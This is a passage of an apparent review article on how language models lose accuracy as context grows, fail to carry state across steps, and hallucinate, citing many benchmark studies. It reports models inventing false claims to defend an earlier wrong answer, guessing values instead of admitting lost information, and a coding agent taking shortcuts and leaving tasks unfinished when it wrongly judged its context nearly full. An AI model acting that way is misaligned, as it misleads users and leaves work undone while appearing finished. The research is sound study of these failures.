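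In the simplest test, models had to copy a text that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it, such as "apples" among "apple". Every model got worse as the text grew. Some kept repeating the common word until they reached their output limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro began to produce strings that were not in the input, and in a 5,000-word test Qwen3-8B wrote about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach.

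The score for this test was adjusted for length, so a small constant chance of miscopying each word would not have lowered it. But the output grew along with the input, so self-conditioning may explain some of the decline.

The needle tests have a different weakness. The question stays the same, but the answer is harder to find in a longer text, so a model that fails may not have found the sentence that contains it.

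### When the model can recite the evidence

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule out that possibility. They took short problems that models usually solve, split each into evidence and a question, and put filler between the two. The problems were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), short programming tasks (HumanEval), and a task of their own that listed the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three.

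Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, first had to recite the evidence and the question word for word. A single wrong character counted as a failure. When filler stretched MMLU problems to 30,000 tokens, Llama recited 970 out of 1,000 perfectly, the same number as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. On the variable sums, its accuracy fell from 96% to below 40% with only about 7,000 tokens of context, while its recitation score fell by 8%.

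The model recited and solved the problems in separate requests, so it may have overlooked part of a problem while solving it, even if it could recite the whole problem when asked. The next three experiments make it less likely that such oversights are the whole explanation.

In the first, Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces, which contain nothing a model could confuse with the evidence. Both models did better than they had with the essays but still lost accuracy on every task. With 30,000 spaces, Llama's accuracy fell by 48 percentage points on the sums and Mistral's fell by 30 on GSM8K.

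In one of their examples, the model contradicts itself within a single answer when filler is added. The problem states that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 + 46. Without filler, the model answers 146. After 25,000 spaces, it correctly works out that x2 is 100 and copies the equation for x3. Then, three lines after giving the value of x2, it concludes that it can't find x3 because it doesn't have that value.

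In the second experiment, the spaces came before the evidence, so the evidence was directly before the question. With 30,000 spaces, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and up to 17% for Mistral, so the distance between the evidence and the question was not the only problem.

In the third, they masked the filler, altering the models' calculations so that it had no influence. The models processed only the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but the position numbers still left a gap of up to 30,000 tokens between the two.

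| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, 30,000-token gap | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, 30,000-token gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of three variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| GSM8K | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Nothing in the masked filler could have distracted the models or hidden the evidence, and they still lost between 8 and 50 points.

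The drops of 13.9% to 85% that Du and colleagues report in their summary overstate the losses of the larger models they tested. With 30,000 spaces added, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval, 1 on MMLU and nothing on the sums. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K and lost less than 4 on each of the other tasks. A Claude Sonnet model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU, but random guessing among four options would score 25%, so many of its answers were probably missing or in the wrong form. Du and colleagues didn't test recitation on these three models, partly because the models sometimes refused to recite a long input. The evidence that accuracy falls even when a model can retrieve everything therefore comes from only two small models.

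### Why would length do harm?

One explanation concerns attention, the calculation by which a model decides how much each earlier token should influence the next one. The model gives every earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 points higher than each of *n* filler tokens, which all score the same. Its weight is then

w = e^10 / (e^10 + n).

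With 1,000 filler tokens, the relevant token gets 96% of the weight; with 30,000 it gets 42%, and with a million it gets 2%. To keep the weight from falling, the model would have to raise the relevant token's lead by about 2.3 points each time the filler grew tenfold. A real model makes many such calculations at once, so this example only illustrates how extra text tends to reduce the relevant token's weight.

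Spread-out attention may well contribute to the harm, but it can't account for the results with masked filler. If it were the main cause, masking the filler should have removed most of the harm. Masking cut Mistral's loss on GSM8K by about half, from 30 points to 15. But Llama lost about as much on the sums with masked filler (50 points) as with blank spaces (48), and on HumanEval it lost far more with masked filler (50 points) than with blank spaces (19).

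A second explanation concerns position encoding, the part of a model that represents the order of tokens and how far apart they are. In training texts, sentences often depend on something a few lines back but rarely on something 30,000 tokens back. A model may therefore be poorly prepared for large distances even if they fit within its context window. Du and colleagues connect their results to earlier research that attributes such problems to this kind of bias, and the masking experiment is the best evidence for it, because only the distance changed. The evidence is imperfect, though, because a gap of thousands of masked tokens is itself an unusual input that probably never appeared in training.

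The distance between evidence and question can't be the only cause either, because accuracy also fell when the two were side by side after a long run of spaces. The experiments fit a mixture of causes better than any single one.

The third explanation, a shortage of long training examples, overlaps with the second. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) calls the result "shallow long-context adaptation", meaning the model has adapted to short and medium contexts but not really to long ones. Developers often extend a model's window after its main training. Hong and colleagues did this with the Qwen models, adjusting the position encoding to extend the window from 32,768 tokens to 131,072. Testing this explanation directly would require training the same model with different amounts of long text, which neither study did.

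Models also reason less when the context is longer. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on average, and longer prompts shortened it by 50%. Adding earlier turns to a chat also shortened reasoning gradually. On 30 competition mathematics problems, each run 50 times, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones. Shorter reasoning could explain why long contexts harm performance on harder tasks more than on simple lookups, although the experiment doesn't prove that it caused the wrong answers.

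### Does the trouble start near the limit?

Accuracy usually starts to fall well before the context window is full. Llama 3.1 8B has a window of 128,000 tokens, but its score on the variable sums had more than halved by about 7,000 tokens, when the window was around 6% full.

*ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on contexts from 8,000 to a million tokens. Most lost about the same amount of accuracy with each doubling of the context, up to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that point the models diverged, and the accuracy of some dropped sharply. A million-token window is only about an eighth full at 128,000 tokens.

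*Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* reports that performance drops sharply at half the maximum context length. On a reading-comprehension task, the score fell to about 0.30 at around 64,000 tokens, 45.5% below its average at shorter lengths. That is half of a 128,000-token window, but the drop could depend on the absolute number of tokens rather than the fraction of the window filled. Separating the two would require comparing models with different window sizes.

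Du and colleagues' masking results allow a rough comparison between the effects of absolute length and the share of the window filled. A gap of 30,000 tokens takes up less than a quarter of Llama's window but more than 90% of Mistral's, which holds 32,000. Both models lost 52% of their starting accuracy on the variable sums and 23% on GSM8K, and Llama lost the larger share on the other two tasks. If the filled share were decisive, Mistral's accuracy should have fallen much more than Llama's. The models differ in other ways too, so these results at most suggest that absolute length matters more.

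Results from larger models are also evidence against a general threshold at half the window. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on a retrieval test with contexts of 512,000 to a million tokens, a range that begins at about half its window. A small window can also hide a decline. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.2 was tested only up to 256,000 tokens, the limit of its window. GPT-5.4 had a window of a million tokens, and its scores declined beyond 256,000.

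### Hurrying near the end

Information about how much room is left in the context window, right or wrong, might also change how a model behaves. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, described this in 2025 after rebuilding Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its window was nearly full, even with plenty of room remaining. It also tended to underestimate the remaining space.

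As a workaround, Cognition enabled a window of a million tokens but used no more than 200,000 of them, and the model stopped taking shortcuts. This suggests that the model had been reacting to its estimate of the remaining space, because the amount of text it handled stayed within the old limit. However, this is one developer's account of one model, not a controlled experiment. The shorter reasoning in *Reasoning Shift* must have another cause, since it began after a few hundred tokens, when no sensible estimate could have shown the window to be nearly full.

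A scaffold can reduce the effect of length by keeping the context short, but a model that stops early because it predicts it will run out of room may need only a larger context window or a more accurate token count.

### How much of the effect remains in late 2026?

OpenAI's MRCR v2 test hides several requests with the same format, along with their replies, in a very long conversation. The model must reproduce the reply to a specific request, such as the fifth. The version with eight requests has the same number of near matches at every conversation length, so it comes fairly close to holding difficulty fixed. The GraphWalks scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as Agentpedia reports them. They are F1 scores, which are lower when a model misses nodes or wrongly includes others.

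| Test | Context in tokens | Earlier model | Later model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MRCR v2, eight requests | 256,000–512,000 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 91.5% | GPT-6 Astra: 100.0% |
| MRCR v2, eight requests | 512,000–1 million | GPT-5.6 Sol: 73.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 96.3% |
| GraphWalks, outward search | 256,000 | Claude Opus 4.8: 85.9 | Claude Mythos 5: 91.1 |
| GraphWalks, outward search | 1 million | Claude Opus 4.8: 68.1 | Claude Mythos 5: 79.4 |
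| GraphWalks, parent nodes | 1 million | Claude Opus 4.8: 83.3 | Claude Mythos 5: 97.5 |

On MRCR, GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost 18 points between the two ranges, while GPT-6 Astra lost less than 4. The blogger Simon Willison took the result as a sign that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long contexts. That seems about right for finding an exact passage. These two models' scores can be compared with each other, but *Long Context Benchmarks* warns that MRCR scores from different sources aren't directly comparable.

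On GraphWalks, Mythos 5 scores 97.5 at a million tokens when it has to find a node's parents, the nodes that link directly to it. At the same length, it scores 79.4 on the outward search, where each stage depends on the one before. The context is equally long in both tasks, so the 18-point difference must come from what the model has to do with it. The search score also falls by almost 12 points between 256,000 tokens and a million, but the network grows too, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the drop comes from the longer context.

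Other tests from 2026 show that the improvement hasn't reached every model. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and only one showed no decline in accuracy. MiniMax M2 fell from 95.25% to 89.27%. The drop varied even among closely related models, with GLM 4.6 losing 7.45 points, GLM 4.5 losing 9.97 and the smaller GLM 4.5 Air losing 20.45. Larger models didn't always do better, though. One with 405 billion weights fell from 12th place to 17th, behind several much smaller ones. Most models also made up more answers about things that weren't in the documents. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 41.67% to 53.89%.

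Reasoning partly offsets the loss of accuracy in longer contexts. In *ATLAS*, reasoning models scored higher on average than non-reasoning models at every length and lost a smaller proportion of their accuracy. Between 128,000 and a million tokens, though, they could still lose as many points as non-reasoning models.

*LEAPS* (October 2026) tests three abilities separately, at context lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Recall stayed fairly steady. Some models at first got better at learning a pattern from examples, because a longer context contained more examples, but then got worse. State tracking, or keeping a value up to date through a series of changes, declined smoothly as the context grew. Across the test, scores fell by as much as 80%.

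Recall is enough to find the month 4 invoice in the accounts, even among 130 months of other text, but working out the closing balance requires state tracking. Longer inputs in *LEAPS* also contain longer chains of changes, so the decline in accuracy reflects both the added length and the added dependent steps.

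## What breaks first when each step needs the result of an earlier one?

Models usually calculate correctly within a step and make mistakes when carrying a value, or their place in the procedure, to the next step. Three studies from September and October 2026 that score the parts of each step separately support this, at least for steps that are easy on their own. One wrong or missing value then makes many later answers wrong, so inherited errors can outnumber new ones.

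An overall score doesn't show what broke first. A wrong closing balance in a set of accounts, for example, could come from a miscopied opening balance, a bad sum or a skipped month. To identify the cause, the experimenter needs a task where they know every intermediate value in advance.

### A hash in 196 tool calls

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, used MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint called a digest. MD5 starts with four fixed numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each between 0 and about 4.3 billion, and changes them over 64 rounds. Each round combines all four with a piece of the text and a constant to produce one new number. The numbers then move along by one place:

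(a, b, c, d) ← (d, new number, b, c).

Each round starts from the previous round's result. A single wrong digit changes the digest beyond recognition, so a model can't reach the answer by guessing.

In the main experiment, seven exact tools did all the arithmetic. The model had to call them in the right order, copy the current numbers into each call, and move those numbers along after each round. Each of the 64 rounds needed three calls, with two more to set up and two to finish, for a total of 3 × 64 + 4 = 196 calls.

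An ordinary program can compute the same digest and list the correct input for each of the 196 calls. The run went wrong at the first call whose input differs from that list. Pai and Xian then put that one slip into the ordinary program and let it run to the end. If the program's wrong digest matches the model's, the model did everything after the slip correctly, and the later wrong values all follow from it. In the accounts, this would mean redoing the books with only the $12,040 slip and checking that the final balance matches the agent's. Pai and Xian report that each failed run had a single original error.

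The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that uses only about 5.5 billion of its 117 billion weights for each token. With one provider, it produced 34 digests, of which 21 (62%) were correct. Under the compounding formula, that corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call. At 99% per call, only 14% of runs would have succeeded. Another 71 sessions with the same provider ended without a digest and are not counted in the 62%, but some of them were development runs that the researchers had stopped. Counting all 105 sessions, the success rate is 20%, or 99.2% per call. The fair figure lies between the two.

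The most common new error was in moving the four numbers along at the end of a round. Other runs skipped or repeated a call, or finished early, in one case after 172 calls. In seven long runs, the model lost its place and jumped from round 39 to round 48, which happened in no successful run. MD5's rounds come in four blocks of 16, and these seven runs left out exactly the second half of the third block.

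In a second version, another copy of the model did the arithmetic in place of the exact tools. It typically erred by reaching the right sum and then subtracting 2³² once instead of twice. Taking the majority of three answers removed almost all of these errors. Voting had barely helped in the running-sum task, where all the votes came from the same history, but here each calculation started with an empty context. Even when Pai and Xian corrected every calculation, a run in which the first copy had carried a number wrongly still failed.

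Success also depended on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its context. Without it, runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls, even if the same text appeared in the model's visible messages instead. The thinking models in the running-sum task did well without their old reasoning, probably because each answer contained the latest total, which was all the next turn needed. MD5 also requires keeping track of the current step in a long procedure. Another possible explanation is that gpt-oss may need its earlier reasoning to be in the same part of the context as it was during training.

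### A missing value or an inherited one

In the MD5 runs, the model miscopied numbers it had received. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) instead tests how removing values affects later steps.

The main task has 64 steps. Each step supplies a new number and refers to two of the previous 16 answers, and the model adds all three and keeps the last four digits. At every step, the model gets a fresh, short context containing only its most recent answers. The last 16 answers are always enough, but with only the last 12, the model can't do a step that refers to the answer from 14 steps ago.

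This makes it possible to distinguish three kinds of error. In a computation error, the model has the right inputs but gives a wrong answer. In a state-supply error, a result it needs is unavailable. In a cascade error, it uses an earlier answer that was wrong.

In one complete run with 12 answers available, the first error came at step 14, the first step with a missing value. Over the whole run, 19 steps had direct state-supply errors, where a needed value was missing, and 26 had cascade errors, where an earlier answer was wrong. The remaining 19 answers were correct, so grading only the answers would give the model 30%. But it made no independent computation errors, since it added correctly whenever it had two earlier answers to add, even if those answers were wrong.

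The zero is partly a result of the design. Mehrotra and colleagues first checked which models could do the task with full information. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no errors, and they excluded GPT-4.1 Mini because it scored 4%. In a harder task, where each step required picking the highest values from several lists, Haiku made computation errors on 22.4% of steps even with full information. Carrying state is therefore the weak point only when the step itself is well within the model's ability.

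The damage from a missing value depends on how later steps use it. In a second task, the model alternated between storing a number and recalling an earlier one, so a failed recall did not affect any other step.

| Recent answers available | Store and recall | Add two earlier answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 87.5% | 29.2% |
| 8 | 77.3% | 16.1% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 8.9% |

The table slightly exaggerates the contrast, because half the steps in the store-and-recall task only store a number and are always correct. A comparison within the addition task measures the cascade better. With 8 answers available, missing values alone would have left accuracy at 36%, but inherited errors more than halved that, to 16.1%. In a third task, where each step took the largest of several numbers, a missing value often did no harm because it wasn't the largest.

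To confirm that the missing value caused the errors, Mehrotra and colleagues put it back. On the affected recall steps, accuracy was 11.3% with nothing added, 100% with the right number and 0% with an irrelevant number of the same length. The models had enough room throughout, and the extra tokens helped only when they contained the right number.

A model can also rebuild a lost answer by redoing the steps that led to it, but those steps may depend on others that are lost too. Recovering one late answer took 13 calculations on average in a simple chain, and 45 when each step could draw on up to four earlier ones. In 88 trials, models chose which earlier steps to read while a program did the calculations. They succeeded in 69, always with the fewest possible reads, and in the other 19 they stopped before recovering the answer.

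### A counter that broke in every run

In Serval's ledger task, the key value the model must carry from step to step is about as simple as such a value can be. The model receives 400 records, one per message. Each contains a four-character code, two whole numbers and a random string. The model replies with one line containing the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code has appeared before, the model must report a duplicate instead of processing the record. Its replies, including any mistakes, stay in the history.

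Serval scored each part of the line separately. In 20 runs of Qwen3-8B, the counter was correct at all 8,000 steps. Errors in the codes and sums stayed at about 0.4% per step, although the data don't rule out a moderate rise. Duplicate recognition got worse, with a hazard of 0.0019 before step 200 and 0.011 afterward.

That rise doesn't show that the same judgment became less reliable, because later steps were also harder and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the longer context. Repeats from 150 and 300 steps back could occur only late in a run, and after step 200 the model missed 28 of 160 of them. For repeats from 5 or 40 steps back, it missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after. It also reported new codes as duplicates 39 times in 3,740 steps after step 200, compared with once in 3,860 before, but by then it had many more old codes to confuse them with.

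Serval then inserted extra text before each record. The table shows the results from the second of two machines.

| Text before each record | Runs with a counter error | Lines with a wrong counter | Errors in code or sum | Prompt at step 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0.77% | 5,861 tokens |
| Irrelevant text | 20 of 20 | 63% | 0.58% | 6,668 tokens |
| List of codes already seen | 20 of 20 | 84% | 0.57% | 6,250 tokens |

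The irrelevant text made the prompt only 14% longer, and no run used more than 60% of the context window, so a lack of room can't explain the failures. The list of codes cut duplicate-recognition errors by about three quarters, but the counter failed sooner with the list than with the irrelevant text, typically by step 18. A scaffold that adds helpful information to every message could therefore improve one part of a task while making another worse, and a single score might show only the improvement.

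Serval first thought that the content of the list caused the counter to fail. A follow-up replaced the real codes with invented ones in the same layout, and the counter failed in 19 of 20 runs with each version. Serval withdrew the explanation, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out an effect of content.

The model rarely corrected a wrong counter on its own. In another follow-up, Serval added 10 to the counter in one of the model's own replies, somewhere after step 100, and changed nothing else. All 20 runs carried on from the wrong number. When each later message began with an exact reminder of the last valid count, all 20 returned to the right number within two steps. The model probably adds 1 to whatever number it last wrote, so it carries any error forward.

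The reminder also worked when irrelevant text arrived at every step. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone, in 19 with added filler as long as the reminder, and in none with the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 5 never recovered, 4 recovered but later failed again, and 4 recovered and stayed correct to the end. One recovered only briefly, and the last had too few steps left to judge.

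These results come from one author and one small model, run with thinking switched off and its weights compressed to 4 bits. The reminder came from a program that already had the correct count, which a real scaffold might not have. Larger models from the same family recognised duplicates more reliably, but the largest, with 32 billion weights, made counter errors in 2 of 20 runs without any inserted text. The counter's perfect record is also weak evidence about harder values, since the running sum, which needs a lookup and an addition at every turn, deteriorated without any disturbance.

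### Cascades in agents' work

Agents show a similar delay between an error and its effects. In their study of dependable agents, Wang and colleagues cite 1,794 annotated coding runs in which the first error usually came early and its symptoms much later. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that mistakes cluster. In software engineering, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% after a correct one. In computer-use tasks, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%.

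Cascades probably account for part of this gap, but self-conditioning or a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce one. The types of mistake are better evidence. Faulty reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. So a run often starts with a bad plan and accumulates bad actions that follow from it. Language models acting as judges assigned these categories.

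Mehrotra and colleagues looked for signs of lost information in logs from 4,987 runs of real software work. Agents that failed were slower to return to relevant files as those files moved further back in the history. The relative rate of rereading fell by about 5% each time the distance doubled. The amount of information a task required did not clearly predict failure once the researchers adjusted for the task's difficulty.

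### Keeping track of several versions

In an office job, the state carried from one step to the next is rarely a single number. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has 68 data-analysis tasks, with 2,225 requests in all, built from public notebooks on the data-science site Kaggle. An agent works through about 33 requests per task in a programming notebook that keeps its variables between requests. On average, a request depends directly on about three earlier ones, and the farthest of them is 11 requests back.

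A user might define active customers as those with at least 10 sessions, then later change the cutoff to 20. The user next asks what a cutoff of 5 would give, for that question only. The cutoff then returns to 20 until the user asks for a result under the original cutoff of 10. The agent has to keep track of which cutoff is in force, which was temporary and which to restore.

| Model | Average score | New definition | Update | Temporary change | Return to an earlier version |
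| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.5% | 52.4% | 41.1% | 36.7% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 46.8% | 35.0% | 28.9% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.6% | 44.2% | 31.0% | 31.5% | 21.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.7% | 43.0% | 30.1% | 26.4% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.0% | 35.7% | 23.9% | 19.2% | 16.8% |

The makers of all five models have since released newer ones. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task. This drop doesn't isolate the effect of a filling context, because the requests also get harder. The first request can't depend on anything earlier, and a request can ask for a return to an old version only once one exists. The score also counts errors carried over from earlier steps, which build up over a task.

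Xu and colleagues had a coding agent classify 3,207 wrong answers by their main cause. Three of the categories concern long tasks in particular, and together they accounted for 52% (GPT-5.4) to 69% (Kimi K2.6) of each model's failures. Cascades were the most common of the three, followed by state-management errors, in which the agent follows the wrong branch of the analysis, keeps using a stale definition after an update, or fails to restore the version the user asked for. Failures to recall earlier information were the least common.

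People who labelled a sample without seeing the agent's labels agreed with them 81.5% of the time, which is good enough for the broad ranking. The bigger weakness is that the agent assigned each wrong answer only one main cause. Serval's first scoring method had a similar limitation, and in one set of runs it hid 37 of the 45 errors in codes and sums because the same lines also had a wrong counter. An answer labelled as a cascade could also contain a new mistake.

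Xu and colleagues also tried clearing GPT-5.4's notebook once during each task while leaving the conversation in its context, so the agent had to rebuild its variables from the history. Later answers improved slightly in tasks that had been going badly or moderately well, but became substantially worse in tasks that had been going well. This would make sense if the reset removed corrupted values in the first group and correct ones in the second. But the researchers measured the change from the same scores they used to group the tasks. Tasks that score unusually low or high by chance tend to move back toward the average when repeated, so part of the pattern would appear even if the reset did nothing.

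### When the steps belong to the machine

Newer models also do worse on longer chains in *ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), but there the steps are the stages of a machine. The model writes a program for the 3D software Blender that builds a working machine, in which a ball might roll down a ramp, knock over dominoes and tip a seesaw. The machines have 4 to 13 stages, and each stage must set off the next. Another model watches the result and scores each stage from 0 to 10.

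| Model and setting | Average score per stage |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold | 5.25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold | 4.08 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 2.47 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 alone | 1.84 |

When their programs failed to run, the models working alone got help only with the technical faults. Fable 5.1 working alone dropped sharply at around five stages. GPT-6 Astra working alone and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code declined more gradually, and at 13 stages each scored about a fifth of what it had scored on short machines. GPT-6 Astra in Codex declined least.

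The 13 stages are parts of the machine, not turns of the agent's loop. A model working alone writes the whole program in one answer, and its context is far from full. Adding stages makes the design problem larger because more parts have to fit together in space and trigger each other.

Some decline would follow even if every stage were equally hard. Suppose each stage works with probability p as long as the one before it worked, and nothing moves after the first failure. The expected share of working stages in a machine with n stages is

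(p + p² + … + pⁿ) / n.

With p = 0.8, that share is 59% for 4 stages and 29% for 13. For any p, the share for 13 stages is at least 4/13, or 31%, of the share for 4. A fall to one fifth is steeper than a constant p allows, which suggests that individual stages also get harder in longer machines. The comparison is rough because the judge can give partial credit, but it fits Peng and colleagues' view that the difficulty lies in connecting many stages.

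Performance doesn't have to decline over a long task, though. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 tasks, such as repairing a scientific program or reproducing an experiment, and scored their progress every 30 minutes. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.29 after half an hour to 0.43 at the end. Out of 1,145 runs, only 65 finished clearly below their score at 30 or 60 minutes. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, essentially completed only 48.1% of the tasks, which means that many runs made progress without completing the task.

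In such tasks, finished work stays in files, and the agent can run its program to see whether it works. The runs that lost progress were mostly in games and puzzles, where a later move can destroy what earlier moves achieved.

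## When does a model invent an answer instead of saying that it has lost the information?

An agent that no longer has the month 4 invoice in its context can say so, make up an amount, or repeat a wrong amount from an earlier report. Models seem most likely to admit that they lack the information when asked about one specific item whose value nobody could guess. They are more likely to state something false when it supports a claim they have already made, or when the context suggests a plausible value.

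As the context fills up, some models invent more answers, while others decline to answer more often. In a test from July 2026, five models never invented answers to questions about facts missing from the text, whatever its length, but as it grew they more often declined to answer questions about facts that were there. In a study from late 2025, several open models invented more answers as the context grew. One of them made up answers to 7% of questions about missing information at 32,000 tokens and to 70% at 200,000.

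### Admit, guess or repeat

If the agent reports that the invoice is no longer in its context, it can reopen the ledger with one tool call. Such a report does harm only when it is false, because the agent then repeats work or stops without answering even though the answer was in its context.

A guess becomes the next step's input. If the agent guesses that the invoice was for $380 and then drafts a letter to the supplier, it takes the $380 from its context, where the guess looks just like a figure copied from the ledger. A later summary may state it as a finding. The damage from a wrong guess depends on how much work follows. If the missing figure is a closing balance with 100 months still to go, a wrong guess makes all 100 balances wrong, so a guess that is 95% likely to be right produces five wrong balances on average.

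An error repeated from the context is the hardest kind to notice. If an agent copies a wrong closing balance for March, $12,040, from its context, checking the answer against the context won't reveal the mistake. Asking again probably won't help either, because the agent can copy the same figure again. Guesses are more likely to vary between attempts. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it.

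The paper argues that the objectives used in training would lead to errors even if the training data contained none. Grading can make this worse, because a test that gives zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know" favours guessing, however small the chance of being right. In the accounts, however, a wrong balance does far more damage than a missing one.

### Defending an early mistake

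A model can also invent a fact that supports something it has already written. Suppose the user asks whether the firm paid a supplier twice, and the model begins its answer with "Yes". To stay consistent, it has to name two payments. If the ledger shows only one, the model may make up the other. The same model might correctly say no if asked separately whether there was a second payment.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of questions. Both models often gave a wrong answer and then backed it up with at least one false claim, which the paper calls snowballing. In separate checks, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%, so most of the false claims didn't come from ignorance. The researchers designed the questions to bring out this behaviour, which means the percentages don't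 show how often it happens in ordinary work. Both models are also long out of date.

Snowballing is narrower than self-conditioning, because the new error defends a particular old one.

### The same step with and without the reasoning before it

Thinking models don't have to begin with a "Yes" and then justify it, but they can still make a false claim partway through their reasoning. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for facts that a model gets wrong while reasoning but gets right when asked about them separately. They call these errors context-sensitive factual hallucinations.

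Researchers tested two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on 2,500 maths problems. When an answer was wrong, a much larger model located the faulty step and decided whether that step conflicted with the context or made a false factual claim. The larger model rewrote each false claim as a standalone question, which the researchers put to the small model without any of the earlier reasoning. They classed the error as a knowledge gap if the small model got the question wrong again, and as context-sensitive if it answered correctly.

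A second large model then repeated the classification for the Instruct version, with similar results.

| Outcome | Judged by Qwen3-235B | Judged by gpt-oss-120b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| False fact, but right when asked alone | 22.8% | 21.0% |
| False fact, and wrong when asked alone | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Conflict with the context | 7.1% | 10.2% |

When the model stated a false fact, it could give the right one on its own in 86% of cases according to the first judge and 83% according to the second.

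These figures probably overstate the influence of the preceding reasoning, because asking again gives the model a second attempt as well as a clean context. If a model misstates a fact at random one time in 20, asking again will produce the right answer 19 times in 20, with or without the preceding reasoning. A fair comparison would also have the model redo the step with that reasoning still in its context.

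Another of their experiments is better evidence that the context matters. Adding irrelevant conditions to school maths problems lowered the Instruct model's accuracy from 89.7% to 75.1% and the Thinking model's from 94.8% to 81.5%. A language model wrote the extra conditions and was told to leave the answer unchanged. Any conditions that changed the answer by mistake would have exaggerated the drop.

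Hu and colleagues also trained the Instruct model to favour steps that agreed with its other attempts at the same problem. Context-sensitive errors fell from 22.8% of answers to 16.9%, while knowledge gaps fell only from 3.8% to 3.2%. This difference makes sense if the model usually has the right fact and only sometimes gets it wrong.

### When another agent reads the claim

A second model might be more likely to correct a false claim because it didn't generate the claim itself. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which two or three models answered the same question in turn, each given the earlier answers. The questions covered ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored them from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that the facts supported less.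 In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first model to 0.27 for the last.

The study also followed claims from one model to the next. The next model corrected 35.2% of them and made another 19.4% less wrong. False claims survived unchanged in 21.3% of cases and got worse in 7.3%. The claim disappeared in 11.4% of cases, and in 3.8% the next model distorted or removed true information. Some of the improvement therefore came from saying less, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

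The fall in the score could reflect differences between the models. Each model's average score exactly matches the average for one position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment and Llama 3 70B always went third. But trials with other orders suggest that reading the earlier answers also helped. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was about 0.33, well below the 0.42 it got when it went first.

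A more direct test would be to plant a known error in the first answer and track it through the later ones. Jamshidi and colleagues describe this test, as well as chains of five and seven models, but report no results for either.

False claims can spread when agents read each other's answers repeatedly. In Jamshidi (2026), *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, six agents discussed 1,317 questions over five rounds. Without safeguards, hallucination grew by a factor of 1.34, and by 1.45 in networks where a few agents had most of the connections. A false claim in a network can return to the agent that made it with apparent support from others, whereas in a chain each model reviews a claim once and passes it on. Checking claims against outside sources and reducing the influence of unreliable agents reduced the growth factor from 1.34 to 1.08.

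Both studies used general-knowledge questions, where errors are easier to correct than in most agent work. A second model may have learned about photosynthesis in training, but it can't have learned the amount of a small firm's invoice. If the first agent passes on an invented amount of $380, the second can correct it only by checking the ledger.

### Two thousand facts in a short summary

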